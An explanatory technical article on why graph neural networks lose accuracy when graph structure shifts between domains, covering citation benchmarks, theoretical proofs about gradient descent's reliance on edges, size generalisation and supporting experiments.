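# Why graph neural networks fail on graphs with different structure, and what adversarial edge masks do about it

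## Graph neural networks and what changes between domains

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network for data with connections, such as papers that cite one another, users who follow one another, or atoms that share a bond. For each item, it computes a description from the item's own data and the data of the items connected to it, then uses that description to make a prediction. GNNs often lose accuracy on graphs whose connections follow a different pattern from those they trained on. Some remedies weaken or delete connections during training, and in some versions a second network learns which deletions hurt the GNN's predictions most.

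In a common test, a classifier sorts computer science papers into five research areas (computer vision, databases, networking, information security and artificial intelligence) using their citations and the words in their abstracts. It trains on two collections of papers and is tested on a third that it has never seen. The usual collections are ACMv9, from the publisher ACM, with 9,360 papers and 15,602 citation links; Citationv1, from Microsoft Academic Graph, with 8,935 papers and 15,113 links; and DBLPv7, from the DBLP bibliography, with 5,484 papers and 8,130 links. The collections also cover different periods. *Domain Adaptive Unfolded Graph Neural Networks* (2024) dates the ACM papers to 2000–2010, the Microsoft ones to before 2008 and the DBLP ones to 2004–2008. *Graph Augmentation for Cross Graph Domain Generalization* (Chen, Zhang and Li, 2025) gives the same dates for the last two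 but places the ACM papers after 2010. A word like "query" probably points to databases in all three collections, but how often databases papers link to each other may depend a good deal on what each collection covers.

### Message passing, attention and masks

A graph consists of nodes (here papers) and edges (here citations, ignoring direction). Each node has a feature vector, here 6,775 numbers recording the words of the paper's abstract. Stacking these vectors gives the feature matrix $\mathbf{X}$. In the adjacency matrix $\mathbf{A}$, the entry $A_{uv}$ is 1 if an edge joins nodes $u$ and $v$, and 0 otherwise. The labels $\mathbf{Y}$ are here the papers' research areas.

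The step that makes a GNN different from an ordinary classifier is message passing, in which a node collects its neighbours' representations along the edges and combines them with its own. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Pairwise Alignment Improves Graph Domain Adaptation*, write it as

$$h_u^{(k+1)} = \text{UPT}\big(h_u^{(k)},\ \text{AGG}(\{\{h_v^{(k)} : v \in \mathcal{N}_u\}\})\big)$$

where $h_u^{(k)}$ is the representation of node $u$ at layer $k$, $\mathcal{N}_u$ is the set of its neighbours, AGG pools the neighbours' representations (often by a sum or a mean) and UPT merges the result with what the node already had. At the first layer the representation is just the feature vector. After two layers a node's representation also depends on the neighbours of its neighbours.

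A toy example shows where the trouble comes from. Suppose the vocabulary has two words, "query" and "packet", and a databases paper uses only the first, so its vector is (1, 0). In one collection it has edges to three papers with vectors (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their mean is (0.67, 0.33), and averaging that with the paper's own vector gives (0.83, 0.17). Now take a second collection with thinner coverage of databases, where the same paper has edges to one (1, 0) paper and two (0, 1) papers. The mean becomes (0.33, 0.67) and the new representation (0.67, 0.33). A classifier that learned on the first collection to answer "databases" whenever the first number exceeds 0.75 now gets this paper wrong, although nobody has touched a word of its abstract. (A real network also multiplies by learned weights and applies a nonlinear function at each layer, which this leaves out.)

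Averaging over neighbours helps when connected nodes tend to share a label, a tendency known as homophily, and does harm when they don't. A graph attention network (GAT) gives each neighbour its own weight, so some can count more than others. It computes a score for every edge from the representations of the two nodes it connects, then rescales the scores so that the weights around each node add up to 1. With weights of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1 on the three neighbours in the first collection, the pooled vector would be (0.9, 0.1) instead of the (0.67, 0.33) that equal weights give. But the network learns the rule that produces these weights from the training graphs, like everything else it learns. In the citation test of Chen and colleagues, a GAT without further help did no better on the unseen collection than a simpler network that sets its weights from the number of edges at each node.

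An edge mask assigns each edge a number from 0 to 1, where 1 keeps the edge and 0 removes it. If the network multiplies each message by its edge's mask value, a value of 0.5 turns the message (0, 1) into (0, 0.5). Mask values can be random, set by a fixed rule or produced by a trained network. An adversarial mask is trained to raise the classifier's loss, as in *EdgeMask-DG* (Bhattacharya and Manwani, 2026).

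### Domains and structural shift

A domain is a source of graphs with its own distribution. Each of the three citation collections is a domain, and so is each country network of the streaming site Twitch, where an edge means that two users follow each other and the task is to predict whether a user uses explicit language. *Domain Adaptive Unfolded Graph Neural Networks* lists 9,498 users and 153,138 edges for Germany, and 7,126 users and 35,324 edges for England, or about 32 connections per German user and 10 per English user. A graph neural network that pools by summing would therefore produce much larger numbers for Germany than for England, even if users in the two countries otherwise behaved alike.

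Structural shift is a change between domains in how nodes connect. Liu and colleagues define it as a difference in the joint distribution of edges $\mathbf{A}$ and labels $\mathbf{Y}$ between the source (training) domain $S$ and the target domain $T$, written $P_S(\mathbf{A},\mathbf{Y}) \neq P_T(\mathbf{A},\mathbf{Y})$. Since $P(\mathbf{A},\mathbf{Y}) = P(\mathbf{A}|\mathbf{Y})\,P(\mathbf{Y})$, the shift can come from either factor. Nodes with given labels may connect differently, which they call conditional structure shift, or the proportions of the labels may change, which is label shift.

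Label shift can change a graph's structure even when the rule that creates edges stays the same. The synthetic graphs in *Structural Alignment Improves Graph Test-Time Adaptation* (2025), for example, have 6,000 nodes in three classes. In the training graphs, two nodes connect with probability 0.01 if they share a class and 0.0025 if they don't. When the classes are equal in size, a node has on average about 20 neighbours from its own class and 10 from the others. When the classes make up 10, 30 and 60 per cent of the graph, a node in the smallest class has on average about 6 neighbours from its own class and 13 or 14 from the others. The share of its neighbours with the same label is therefore two thirds in the balanced graph but less than a third in the unbalanced one, which is a serious difference for a network that averages over neighbours.

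Plain training minimises the average loss on the training data, which is formally called empirical risk minimisation (ERM). *Out-of-Distribution Generalization on Graphs*, a survey by Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), explains that the classifier with the lowest average loss on the training distribution may not have a low expected loss on the test distribution, which is the quantity that matters. ERM does not discourage a model from using an edge pattern that helps prediction in every training graph. An edge is spurious if it helps in the training domains but not elsewhere.

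Domain generalisation aims to train a classifier that works on an unseen target domain without further training, using only labelled data from one or more source domains. Domain adaptation is easier in one respect, because the target's nodes and edges are available during training and only its labels are missing. *Adversarial Deep Network Embedding for Cross-network Node Classification* (Shen, Dai et al., 2020) applies domain adaptation to graphs. A discriminator learns to predict which network a node came from, given the node's representation. The rest of the model learns representations that make this prediction difficult but can still be used to predict the source labels. This makes the two networks' representations more similar, but training can't start until the second network is available, and a third network would need another round of training.

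### New structures and changed meanings

Shifts also differ in whether they change the relation between a graph and its label, and this matters more for a defence than where the shift comes from. *Unleashing the Power of Graph Data Augmentation on Covariate Distribution Shift* (Sui, Wu and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes covariate shift from correlation shift. In a covariate shift, the test data contain kinds of graph that training didn't cover, but each graph's label stays the same, so $P(G)$ changes and $P(Y|G)$ does not. In a correlation shift, $P(Y|G)$ changes, so the same graph now has a different label.

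Their example of a covariate shift comes from chemistry, where each graph is a molecule and the task is to predict one of its properties. Functional groups, small clusters of atoms such as nitrogen dioxide, largely determine the property. The scaffold they attach to, such as a set of carbon rings, often has little to do with it. Chemists train a network on molecules they already have, then want predictions for new molecules whose scaffolds did not appear in training. The functional groups form a stable subgraph (many papers call it invariant or causal), which is a part of the graph whose relation to the label holds in every domain. A network that has learned to use only that part should still work on molecules with new scaffolds.

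*Structural Re-weighting Improves Graph Domain Adaptation* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives a good example of correlation shift from particle physics. Detectors at the Large Hadron Collider record particles from the main collision mixed with particles from background collisions, and the task is to tell them apart. Suppose a particle has three neighbours, one from the main collision and two from the background. When background collisions are numerous, even one neighbour from the main collision is a good sign that the particle came from it too, but when they are few, two background neighbours out of three suggest that the particle came from the background.

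Some invented figures illustrate the reversal. Suppose that in the crowded setting, 40 per cent of a main-collision particle's neighbours are also from the main collision, compared with 10 per cent of a background particle's neighbours. If neighbours are independent, the probability that exactly one of three is from the main collision is 0.43 for a main-collision particle and 0.24 for a background one. A particle with that neighbourhood is therefore more likely to be from the main collision, if both kinds are equally common. In the quiet setting, let the two rates be 90 and 50 per cent. The probabilities become 0.03 and 0.38, so background is now a much better guess. The example isn't a pure correlation shift, because the mix of neighbourhoods changes as well as what each one implies about the label. Real shifts often combine both changes.

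Citation graphs can shift in the same way, since fields cite one another more or less as interdisciplinary work grows or declines. Liu and colleagues calculated a conditional structure shift score of 7.43 between an ACM graph and a DBLP graph, compared with 0.56 to 2.61 for their five other splits.

Correlation shift limits what any defence can do without seeing the target. If the correct answer for a given neighbourhood differs between two domains, a network that gives the same answer in both must be wrong in one of them. *Pairwise Alignment Improves Graph Domain Adaptation* restates a proof of this from the 2023 work. In a constructed pair of random graphs, any encoder shared by both domains has a target error rate of at least 0.25, while an encoder allowed to differ between domains can approach zero error as the graphs grow. Masking edges during training doesn't remove this limit. At best,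 it can teach a network to rely less on such neighbourhoods, which helps only if something else in the data predicts the label.

Papers differ in how they classify shifts between domains. *Revisiting, Benchmarking and Understanding Unsupervised Graph Domain Adaptation* (2024) treats structure shift as a type of covariate shift and assumes that $P(Y|G)$ is the same in both domains, which would exclude the particle example. A claim that a method handles "structure shift" can therefore mean quite different things in different papers.

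### The fixed-features assumption

Most work on structural shift assumes that the features still predict the label when the edges change. Bhattacharya and Manwani assume that the distribution of features $P(\mathbf{X})$ and the distribution of labels given features $P(\mathbf{Y}|\mathbf{X})$ are the same in every domain, and that only the distribution of edges depends on the domain. Chen and colleagues assume the same, and aim for a classifier with the lowest possible loss in the worst environment that could generate the edges.

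The assumption justifies building new edges from feature similarity, because if features behave alike in every domain, edges derived from them should too. It also rules out label shift, since fixing both $P(\mathbf{X})$ and $P(\mathbf{Y}|\mathbf{X})$ fixes the proportions of the labels. A classifier that ignored the edges would therefore have the same expected accuracy in every domain. Edges help only if they add information that a node's own features lack, and the assumption does not guarantee that this information carries over. $P(\mathbf{Y}|\mathbf{X},\mathbf{A})$ can still change between domains, as it does for the colliding particles.

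The assumption fails when the papers themselves, and not just their citations, differ between collections. Authors writing ten years later use different words, which changes $P(\mathbf{X})$. A word like "cloud" can move from one research area to another, which changes $P(\mathbf{Y}|\mathbf{X})$. One collection may hold far more networking papers than the next. These changes are plausible for databases with different owners and periods. Shen and colleagues, whom Chen and colleagues cite for the three citation collections, wrote that connections, attributes and labels all generally vary across networks. So the assumption is at best an approximation for the standard test case. Features can also be stable across domains but contain too little information about the label, which is the explanation Bhattacharya and Manwani suggest for their method's weak results on Facebook-100, a set of social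 networks.

### Shift and attack

A separate line of research studies deliberate attacks, in which someone adds or removes edges to make a GNN fail. For example, a fraudster might link his account to a few respectable ones so that a classifier passes it. Attackers usually try to change few edges, to avoid notice, and pick the ones that will flip a particular prediction. Natural shift isn't designed to cause errors, but it can change nearly every neighbourhood in the graph at once, as between the German and English Twitch networks, though most of the changes may be harmless. Because attacks and natural shift differ in these ways, resistance to one is weak evidence of resistance to the other. A GNN that survives ten malicious edges may still fail on a graph with three times as many edges per node.

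The word "adversarial" is used in both literatures, which causes some confusion. In an adversarial mask, the adversary is part of the training procedure. It makes the classifier's task harder on the source graphs and is not used when the classifier is later applied to a new graph. Its masks stand in for whatever differences the next domain will bring, but nothing in the set-up ensures that the worst deletions on the training graphs resemble those differences.

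## Proofs that training can tie a network to the shape of its training graphs

For some tasks the best classifier ignores the edges. A molecule's mass depends only on which atoms it contains, and someone's postcode may predict their income so well that knowing who their friends are adds very little. But a network may learn to use the edges anyway, and then make mistakes on a graph with different edges.

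Bechler-Speicher, Amos and colleagues (2024) prove in *Graph Neural Networks Use Graphs When They Shouldn't* that gradient descent can tie a simple GNN to the shape of its training graphs. Gradient descent is the standard training method, which repeatedly adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

### A network with two weights

Their network sorts whole graphs into two classes. It multiplies each node's own features by a weight vector $\mathbf{w}_1$ and the sum of its neighbours' features by another, $\mathbf{w}_2$, then adds the results over all nodes (sum pooling). The sign of the total is the predicted class. There is only one layer, with no nonlinear function. A node's features enter the total once through $\mathbf{w}_1$, and once through $\mathbf{w}_2$ for each of its neighbours, so the output is

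$$f = \mathbf{w}_1 \cdot \sum_i \mathbf{x}_i + \mathbf{w}_2 \cdot \sum_i \deg(i)\,\mathbf{x}_i$$

where $\deg(i)$ is the number of neighbours of node $i$. The output depends only on the sum of the features and their degree-weighted sum. Two graphs with the same features and the same degree at every node get the same output, however different their edges are. The proofs therefore concern shifts in degree, like the one between the German and English Twitch networks, and not shifts in which labels connect to which.

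The true label is the sign of $\mathbf{w}^* \cdot \sum_i \mathbf{x}_i$ for some fixed vector $\mathbf{w}^*$, which doesn't involve the edges at all. The network can reproduce it exactly with $\mathbf{w}_2 = 0$. (Some GNNs don't have this option. The graph convolutional network of Kipf and Welling, for example, applies the same weights to a node and its neighbours.)

### Why gradient descent uses the edges

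Many different weights may classify a training set perfectly, and a training algorithm's tendency to find particular ones is called its implicit bias. For linear classifiers, this bias is known exactly. Soudry and colleagues showed that if some weights separate the two classes and the loss has an exponential tail, as the usual classification losses do, the weights grow without limit during training but their direction converges to that of the max-margin solution. This solution is the smallest set of weights that gives every training example an output of at least 1 on the correct side. *Contrastive Neural Algorithmic Reasoning for Graph Coloring* (2026) restates this result and notes that the convergence is logarithmic, which is very slow.

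For the two-weight network, the max-margin solution minimises $\|\mathbf{w}_1\|^2 + \|\mathbf{w}_2\|^2$ subject to $y f \geq 1$ for every training graph, where $y$ is the label, +1 or −1. Now suppose that every training graph is $r$-regular, so that each node has exactly $r$ neighbours. The degree-weighted sum is then just $r$ times the plain sum, and the constraint becomes

$$y\,(\mathbf{w}_1 + r\,\mathbf{w}_2) \cdot \sum_i \mathbf{x}_i \geq 1$$

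A unit of $\mathbf{w}_2$ now moves the output $r$ times as far as a unit of $\mathbf{w}_1$, so small weights can meet the constraint most cheaply by relying on $\mathbf{w}_2$. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues prove in Lemma 3.1 that the solution has $\mathbf{w}_2 = r\,\mathbf{w}_1$. The proof sets the derivatives of the constrained problem to zero, which gives

$$\mathbf{w}_1 = \sum_l \alpha_l y_l \tilde{\mathbf{x}}_l, \qquad \mathbf{w}_2 = r \sum_l \alpha_l y_l \tilde{\mathbf{x}}_l$$

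where $\tilde{\mathbf{x}}_l$ is the feature sum of training graph $l$ and $\alpha_l$ is a multiplier that is positive only for graphs exactly at the margin.

The gradient explains the same result more directly. Since the output changes $r$ times as fast with $\mathbf{w}_2$ as with $\mathbf{w}_1$, every training step changes $\mathbf{w}_2$ $r$ times as much as $\mathbf{w}_1$. A network that starts with both weights at zero therefore has $\mathbf{w}_2 = r\,\mathbf{w}_1$ after every step. More data of the same kind doesn't change this ratio, because every regular training graph changes the weights in the same proportion.

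In a small example, each graph is a ring (2-regular) with one feature per node, the features of each ring add up to +1 or −1, and the label is the sign of that sum. The constraint is $w_1 + 2w_2 \geq 1$, and the smallest weights that meet it are $w_1 = 0.2$ and $w_2 = 0.4$, with squares adding up to 0.2. Ignoring the edges would take $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 0$, with squares adding up to 1. Weight decay, a common remedy for overfitting that penalises large weights, would therefore push this network towards using the edges. A penalty on $w_2$ alone would work better, and Bechler-Speicher and colleagues suggest this for tasks where the graph is known to contribute little.

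The network relies more on the edges when its training graphs are denser. On an $r$-regular graph, the edges contribute a fraction $r^2/(1+r^2)$ of the output, which is 80 per cent for a ring and 99 per cent when each node has ten neighbours.

### From rings to stars

None of this affects accuracy while the test graphs are rings, but the trained network can misclassify a star. In a star whose hub has feature −2 and whose four leaves each have feature +1, the true sum is −2 + 4 = +2, so the label is positive. The hub has four neighbours and each leaf has one, so the degree-weighted sum is 4 × (−2) + 4 × 1 = −4. The network outputs 0.2 × 2 + 0.4 × (−4) = −1.2, which is the wrong class. In effect, it multiplies the hub's feature by 1.8 and each leaf's by 0.6, so the hub counts three times as much as a leaf when all five nodes should count equally.

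Theorem 3.2 turns this into a general statement. There are two distributions of graphs, with features from the same distribution, such that a network trained on unlimited data from one of them has a test error of at least 1/4 on the other. The proof trains on regular graphs and tests on stars, with each feature drawn from a standard normal distribution. As a star grows, the hub's multiplier grows with the number of leaves while each leaf's multiplier stays fixed, so the sign of the output is almost always the sign of the hub's feature. But the hub is only one of $n$ equal terms in the true sum, and its correlation with that sum is $1/\sqrt{n}$. In very large stars, then, the prediction is no better than a coin toss, with an error near 1/2. (In their main text Bechler-Speicher and colleagues describe a proof that uses isolated nodes, but the one in their appendix uses stars.)

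A network trained on rings makes errors even on fairly small stars. If two normal variables have correlation $\rho$, their signs differ with probability $\arccos(\rho)/\pi$. This gives the network an error of 17 per cent on stars with five nodes, 26 per cent with ten and 42 per cent with a hundred.

With normally distributed features, the max-margin problem has no solution in the limit of unlimited data. A large enough training set will contain sums arbitrarily close to zero, and no finite weights can give all of those an output of at least 1. But $\mathbf{w}_2 = r\,\mathbf{w}_1$ is true for finite training sets of every size, so the conclusion still holds.

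Theorem 3.3 gives the opposite case, in which a network trained on unlimited data from $r$-regular graphs has zero error on $r'$-regular graphs, for any $r'$, if the features come from the same distribution. Substituting $\mathbf{w}_2 = r\,\mathbf{w}_1$ gives an output of $(1 + r r')\,\mathbf{w}_1 \cdot \sum_i \mathbf{x}_i$. The factor $1 + r r'$ is always positive, so the network always gets the sign right. For a network trained on rings, this factor is 2.2 times as large on graphs where each node has five neighbours as it is on other rings. In this model, heavy use of the edges therefore causes errors only if the test graphs also have uneven degrees, as many citation and social networks do.

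Most graphs fall between rings and stars. For these, Theorem 3.4 splits the output into the value the network would give on an $r'$-regular graph with the same features, and a remainder due to nodes with more or fewer than $r'$ neighbours. If the remainder is no larger than the regular part for some choice of $r'$, the prediction is right. For the five-node star, the ratio of the remainder to the regular part is $(4 + 2r')/(1 + 2r')$. This is 4 at $r' = 0$, 1.6 at $r' = 2$ and above 1 for every $r'$, so the star never meets the condition. The ratio depends on each graph's features as well as its degrees, so the condition is more useful for explaining a particular prediction than for forecasting accuracy on a whole domain.

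The example also shows why deleting edges in training might help. Suppose a triangle has features −2, 1.5 and 1.5, which add up to +1, and we delete the edge between the two nodes of feature 1.5. The degrees are now 2, 1 and 1, the degree-weighted sum is −1, and the network outputs 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2, which is wrong. Adding this graph to the training set adds the constraint $w_1 - w_2 \geq 1$. The smallest weights that meet both constraints are $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 0$, so a single well-chosen deletion stops the network from using edges. This works so well because the label doesn't depend on the edges. If it did, keeping the old label after deleting an edge could give the network a wrong label to learn from.

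### Deeper networks

Bechler-Speicher and colleagues extend Lemma 3.1 to a network with a final linear layer and to two message-passing layers, and sketch a proof for more layers. On $r$-regular graphs, the neighbour weights and own weights are again aligned in every layer. The edges matter more in deeper networks. If the neighbour weights in both layers of a two-layer network are twice the own weights, as Lemma 3.1 gives for rings, the path that uses no edges contributes 1/25 of the output, compared with 1/5 in a single layer.

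For networks with several layers, the theory of gradient descent guarantees only that the direction of the weights approaches a point satisfying the first-order conditions of the max-margin problem. That point may not be the best solution, but the alignment still holds because it follows from those conditions.

However, all of these networks are linear. Real GNNs apply a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so their output depends on more than the two sums. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues leave nonlinear networks to future work, although their experiments with several nonlinear GNNs suggest the same effect. Their theorems are also about labels for whole graphs, while the labels in the citation and Twitch tasks are for individual nodes.

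*Memorization in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) describes an implicit bias of GNNs towards the graph structure and treats it as an advantage when homophily is high. The same bias might help on one collection of papers and hurt on another.

### When the loss favours the wrong feature

In the ring example, weights that ignore the edges and weights that use them both classify the training data perfectly. Gradient descent finds the weights that use the edges, but a different algorithm could find the ones that ignore them. *Handling Distribution Shifts on Graphs* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example where the wrong weights have a lower average loss, so a better algorithm for minimizing that loss would not help.

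Each node $v$ in their example has two features, $a_v$ and $b_v$, and a numerical label $y_v$:

$$y_v = \frac{1}{|N_v|}\sum_{u \in N_v} a_u + n_v, \qquad b_v = \frac{1}{|N_v|}\sum_{u \in N_v} y_u + m_v + \epsilon$$

Here $N_v$ contains the node and its neighbours, $n_v$ and $m_v$ are standard normal noise, and $\epsilon$ is extra noise with mean zero and a variance that depends on the domain. The feature $a$ helps cause the label, and $b$ is a consequence of it. Wu and colleagues compare $a$ to a paper's publication venue and $b$ to its citation index, with the paper's research area as the label.

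A one-layer graph network predicts $y_v$ as the neighbourhood average of $\theta_1 a_u + \theta_2 b_u$. The weights that work in every domain are $\theta_1 = 1$ and $\theta_2 = 0$. Wu and colleagues prove in Proposition 1 that minimising the average squared error over domains gives instead

$$\theta_1 = \frac{1+\sigma^2}{2+\sigma^2}, \qquad \theta_2 = \frac{1}{2+\sigma^2}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of $\epsilon$ across domains.

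A node whose only neighbour is itself gives the same weights with less algebra. When $\theta_1 = 1 - \theta_2$, the terms in $a$ cancel and the error is $(1-\theta_2)n - \theta_2(m+\epsilon)$. Its mean square is $(1-\theta_2)^2 + \theta_2^2(1+\sigma^2)$, which is smallest at $\theta_2 = 1/(2+\sigma^2)$. With $\sigma = 1$, the network puts a weight of 1/3 on $b$ and has an average squared error of 0.67, compared with 1 if it ignores $b$. In a new domain where $\epsilon$ has a variance of 9, the same weights give an average squared error of 1.56, while ignoring $b$ still gives 1.

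The weight on $b$ rises towards 1/2 as $\sigma$ shrinks, so the problem is worse when the training domains are very similar. Adding more such domains doesn't help.

Wu and colleagues also consider minimising the variance of the loss across domains instead of its average. Any nonzero weight $\theta_2$ on $b$ adds $\epsilon$ to the error, so the loss varies between domains, while $\theta_2 = 0$ keeps it constant. They state in Proposition 2 that only $\theta_1 = 1$, $\theta_2 = 0$ reaches the minimum. But equal loss alone seems too weak to determine $\theta_1$, because a network that always outputs zero also has the same loss in every domain if the distribution of $a$ is fixed. The training method they base on this idea edits edges to imitate new domains and minimises a combination of the variance and the average loss.

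The example covers only a one-layer linear network and a feature that changes between domains. It applies to spurious edges by analogy, since a quantity computed from the edges, such as a node's degree, could serve as $b$.

### From small graphs to large ones

Some structural shifts come from size alone. In a random graph where each pair of nodes connects with probability $p$, a node has about $np$ neighbours, so doubling the number of nodes $n$ while keeping $p$ fixed roughly doubles each node's degree. *From Local Structures to Size Generalization in Graph Neural Networks* (Yehudai, Fetaya and colleagues, 2020) studies why networks trained on small graphs may fail on large ones, and its theorems cover deep nonlinear GNNs.

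A node's $d$-pattern describes its surroundings. The 0-pattern is the node's own feature. The 1-pattern adds the number of neighbours with each feature, the 2-pattern adds the number of neighbours with each 1-pattern, and so on. If all features are the same, a node's 1-pattern is just its degree. A GNN with $d$ layers must give the same output to any two nodes with the same $d$-pattern. Conversely, for any finite set of $d$-patterns and any choice of output for each, some ReLU GNN with $d+2$ layers produces exactly those outputs.

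This freedom makes bad solutions possible. Theorem 5.1 applies when every test graph contains a node whose pattern never occurs in training. If a $d$-layer GNN can solve a task of predicting a number for each graph, then some network with at most $d+3$ layers makes no errors on the training graphs but has an arbitrarily large error on every test graph. The proof gives each node an extra output, equal to 0 for patterns seen in training and 1 for new ones, and multiplies it by a large number at the end. This output is always 0 on the training graphs, so it adds no error there. Theorem 5.2 gives a similar result for labelling nodes. If certain patterns make up 0.9 per cent of training nodes and 60 per cent of test nodes, some network has an error of 0.9 per cent in training and 60 per cent in testing.

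These theorems require only a finite number of possible graphs and a difference in patterns. But they prove that a bad network exists, which is much weaker than proving that training will find it, since almost any flexible model has bad solutions of this kind.

Yehudai and colleagues prove that training goes wrong for one simple task, in which a one-layer linear network must count the edges of a graph with $n$ nodes and $m$ edges. With every node's feature set to 1, the network outputs $n(w_1 + b) + 2m w_2$, where $b$ is a constant added at each node. The solution that works for all graphs is $w_1 + b = 0$ and $w_2 = 1/2$. But if all training graphs have twice as many edges as nodes, $w_1 + b = 2$ and $w_2 = 0$ also fits them perfectly, because the network then counts the nodes and doubles the result. On a graph with 100 nodes and 500 edges, it would answer 200 instead of 500.

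A line of solutions connects these two, and gradient descent with small steps moves to the one closest to its random starting point. The probability of landing exactly on the general solution is zero. Larger training graphs don't help if the ratio of edges to nodes stays fixed, but graphs with different ratios make the network learn the right solution. Penalising the squares of the weights doesn't help either, and in the example it leads to $w_1 = b = 1/9$ and $w_2 = 4/9$, which give an answer of 467 instead of 500. This mistake is in some ways the reverse of the one on stars, since the network gives too much weight to the nodes when only the edges matter.

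For deeper networks the evidence is experimental. Yehudai and colleagues labelled random graphs using a GNN with fixed random weights, then trained another GNN to reproduce the labels, so a solution for all sizes existed. The training graphs had 40 to 50 nodes and an edge probability of $p = 0.3$. The loss was effectively zero on unseen graphs of the same kind, but rose as the test graphs grew to 150 nodes. It rose much less when they lowered $p$ to keep the average degree constant. On graphs with 100 nodes, the loss was lowest at $p = 0.15$, where the average degree is about the same as in training. This is fairly good evidence that the change in degree, rather than size itself, caused most of the failure. Deeper networks also did worse, which fits the theory, because longer patterns are less likely to recur in a new graph.

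### Guarantees from 2025 and 2026

More recent theory is mostly about when a network does carry over to larger graphs. Levin, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *On Transferring Transferability*, treat a graph as equivalent to a larger one in which several identical copies replace each node. They prove that a network carries over between sizes if it gives equivalent graphs the same output and is continuous, so that similar graphs get similar outputs even when their sizes differ. For such a network, the gap between the training loss and the expected loss on arbitrarily large graphs shrinks to zero as the training graphs grow in size and number.

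Random graphs with a fixed $p$ meet the conditions of this guarantee at every size, yet Yehudai and colleagues saw networks fail on exactly these graphs. The guarantee does not cover their networks, which add up the messages from all neighbours, so copying every node doubles the sum and changes the output. Dividing the sum by the number of nodes in the graph avoids this.

Levin and colleagues assume, however, that small and large graphs are random samples from the same graphon, which gives the strength of connection between any two kinds of node. If the rule for connecting nodes changes between domains, as in conditional structure shift, the bound no longer applies. Graphons also suit dense graphs, where a node's degree grows in proportion to the size of the graph. Papers in the ACM collection have only about three links each, which in graphon terms is close to having no edges. According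 to *Looped GNNs Beyond Fixed Depth* (2026), a related theory based on graphops covers sparse graphs as well.

In *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?*, Wittig, Vasileiou and colleagues (2026) prove a stronger, worst-case guarantee for tasks such as finding shortest paths. They choose a finite training set so that every input, of any size, is close to some training example. They also penalise the network if its output could change faster than the correct answer does. A network with a low enough training loss must then be nearly right on every input, because it is nearly right on the closest training example and neither its output nor the correct answer can change much between the two. Nerem and colleagues had earlier shown something similar for a single shortest-path algorithm, Bellman–Ford, but their penalty was not differentiable and so did not fit ordinary gradient training.

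The guarantee applies once training has reached a low loss, but does not show that gradient descent will reach one. It also requires a known limit on how fast the correct answer changes and the freedom to choose training graphs. Neither is available for sorting papers into research areas.

*Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) analyses the training itself, though for a simplified transformer, a network that can exchange information between all nodes at once. The transformer is trained to identify which pairs of nodes have a path between them. Part of the model can take a shortcut by broadcasting information to every node regardless of the edges. Under suitable conditions, if the training penalty for the shortcut on disconnected graphs outweighs its benefit on connected ones, gradient descent can only settle where the shortcut has zero weight. As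 in edge counting, the choice of training graphs determines whether the network learns a rule that works on other graphs.

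## Experiments and measurements that isolate the failure

When a graph neural network loses accuracy between two citation datasets, the cause is hard to identify because the word features, labels and edges all change at once. To measure how much the edges contribute, an experiment has to keep the features and labels fixed and change only the edges.

### The same network with and without edges

Bechler-Speicher and colleagues used a synthetic task called Sum to isolate the failure. Each graph has 20 nodes, and each pair of nodes is connected with probability 0.5. Each node has 128 features drawn from a standard normal distribution. As in their proofs, the label depends only on the sum of the features. They trained the same one-layer network twice, once on these graphs and once with no edges. Unlike the networks in their proofs, this one uses ReLU.

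Averaged over ten runs, accuracy on new graphs was 94.5 per cent with the edges and 97.5 per cent without them, so the edges more than doubled the error rate. Setting the network's neighbour weights to zero would have avoided this. The training and test graphs came from the same distribution, which means useless edges can reduce accuracy even without a structural shift.

They repeated the comparison on two sets of real molecules. The task in Proteins is to predict whether a molecule is an enzyme, and in Enzymes it is to predict which of six types of enzyme it is. A three-layer network scored 67.4 per cent on Proteins with the edges and 74.1 per cent without them. On Enzymes the figures were 55.2 and 64.1 per cent.

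These gaps depend on the experimental protocol. The same paper includes a larger comparison, in which each figure for these two datasets is an average of 30 runs. There, a similar network scored 73.1 per cent on Proteins with the edges, one point less than a network without them. That difference is smaller than the standard deviation of either result. The gap on Enzymes held up better, with scores of 58.2 per cent with the edges and 64.2 per cent without them.

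Bechler-Speicher and colleagues also picked these two datasets because an earlier study by Errica and colleagues had found that networks did best on them without edges. In the larger comparison, which covers eleven datasets and four kinds of GNN, the network without edges beat all four GNNs on only three datasets (Proteins, Enzymes and D&D, another set of molecules). On NCI1, where the task is to predict whether a compound suppresses tumour growth, it scored 72.8 per cent, against 76.5 to 80.5 for the GNNs. Edges are therefore useful more often than not, but a network can't easily learn when to ignore them.

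### Regular graphs, stars and hubs

Bechler-Speicher and colleagues then kept the features and labels of the Sum task and replaced the edges with those of regular graphs, stars, random graphs, or preferential-attachment graphs, which grow by connecting each new node mostly to nodes that already have many neighbours. Accuracy differed a good deal between the four kinds of graph, whereas a network that ignored the edges would have learned equally well from all of them. Regular graphs gave the best results at every size of training set, from 20 graphs to 4,000. Three other kinds of GNN, including a graph attention network, showed similar trends, as did a version of the task with a label for each node, which the paper's theorems don't cover.

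They also measured the ratio of the neighbour weights' size to that of the weights on a node's own features. It was above 1 for every kind of graph that had edges. In linear networks trained on regular graphs, it settled at the number of neighbours per node, as their theory predicts. The networks trained on regular graphs were the most accurate even though they used the edges heavily. Using useless edges seems to do the most damage when degrees are uneven, as in the theory.

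In a test for shift, a linear network was trained on graphs where every node has five neighbours and evaluated on other graphs with the same number of nodes. It made no errors on regular or random graphs. It scored 98.0 or 93.2 per cent on preferential-attachment graphs, depending on how many edges each new node brings, and 75.9 per cent on stars.

These results are better than the theory predicts for new features. If the neighbour weights are five times the own weights and the features are new draws from a normal distribution, the network should misclassify about 7 per cent of random graphs with an edge probability of 0.5, 13 per cent with a probability of 0.2, and 34 per cent of stars. The results are probably better because the test graphs combined the features of the training examples with new edges, as in the theorem by Bechler-Speicher and colleagues that this experiment illustrates.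 A network usually classifies its own training examples with some margin, so it takes a larger disturbance to change the answer. If this explanation is right, the experiment understates the errors on graphs whose features and edges are both new.

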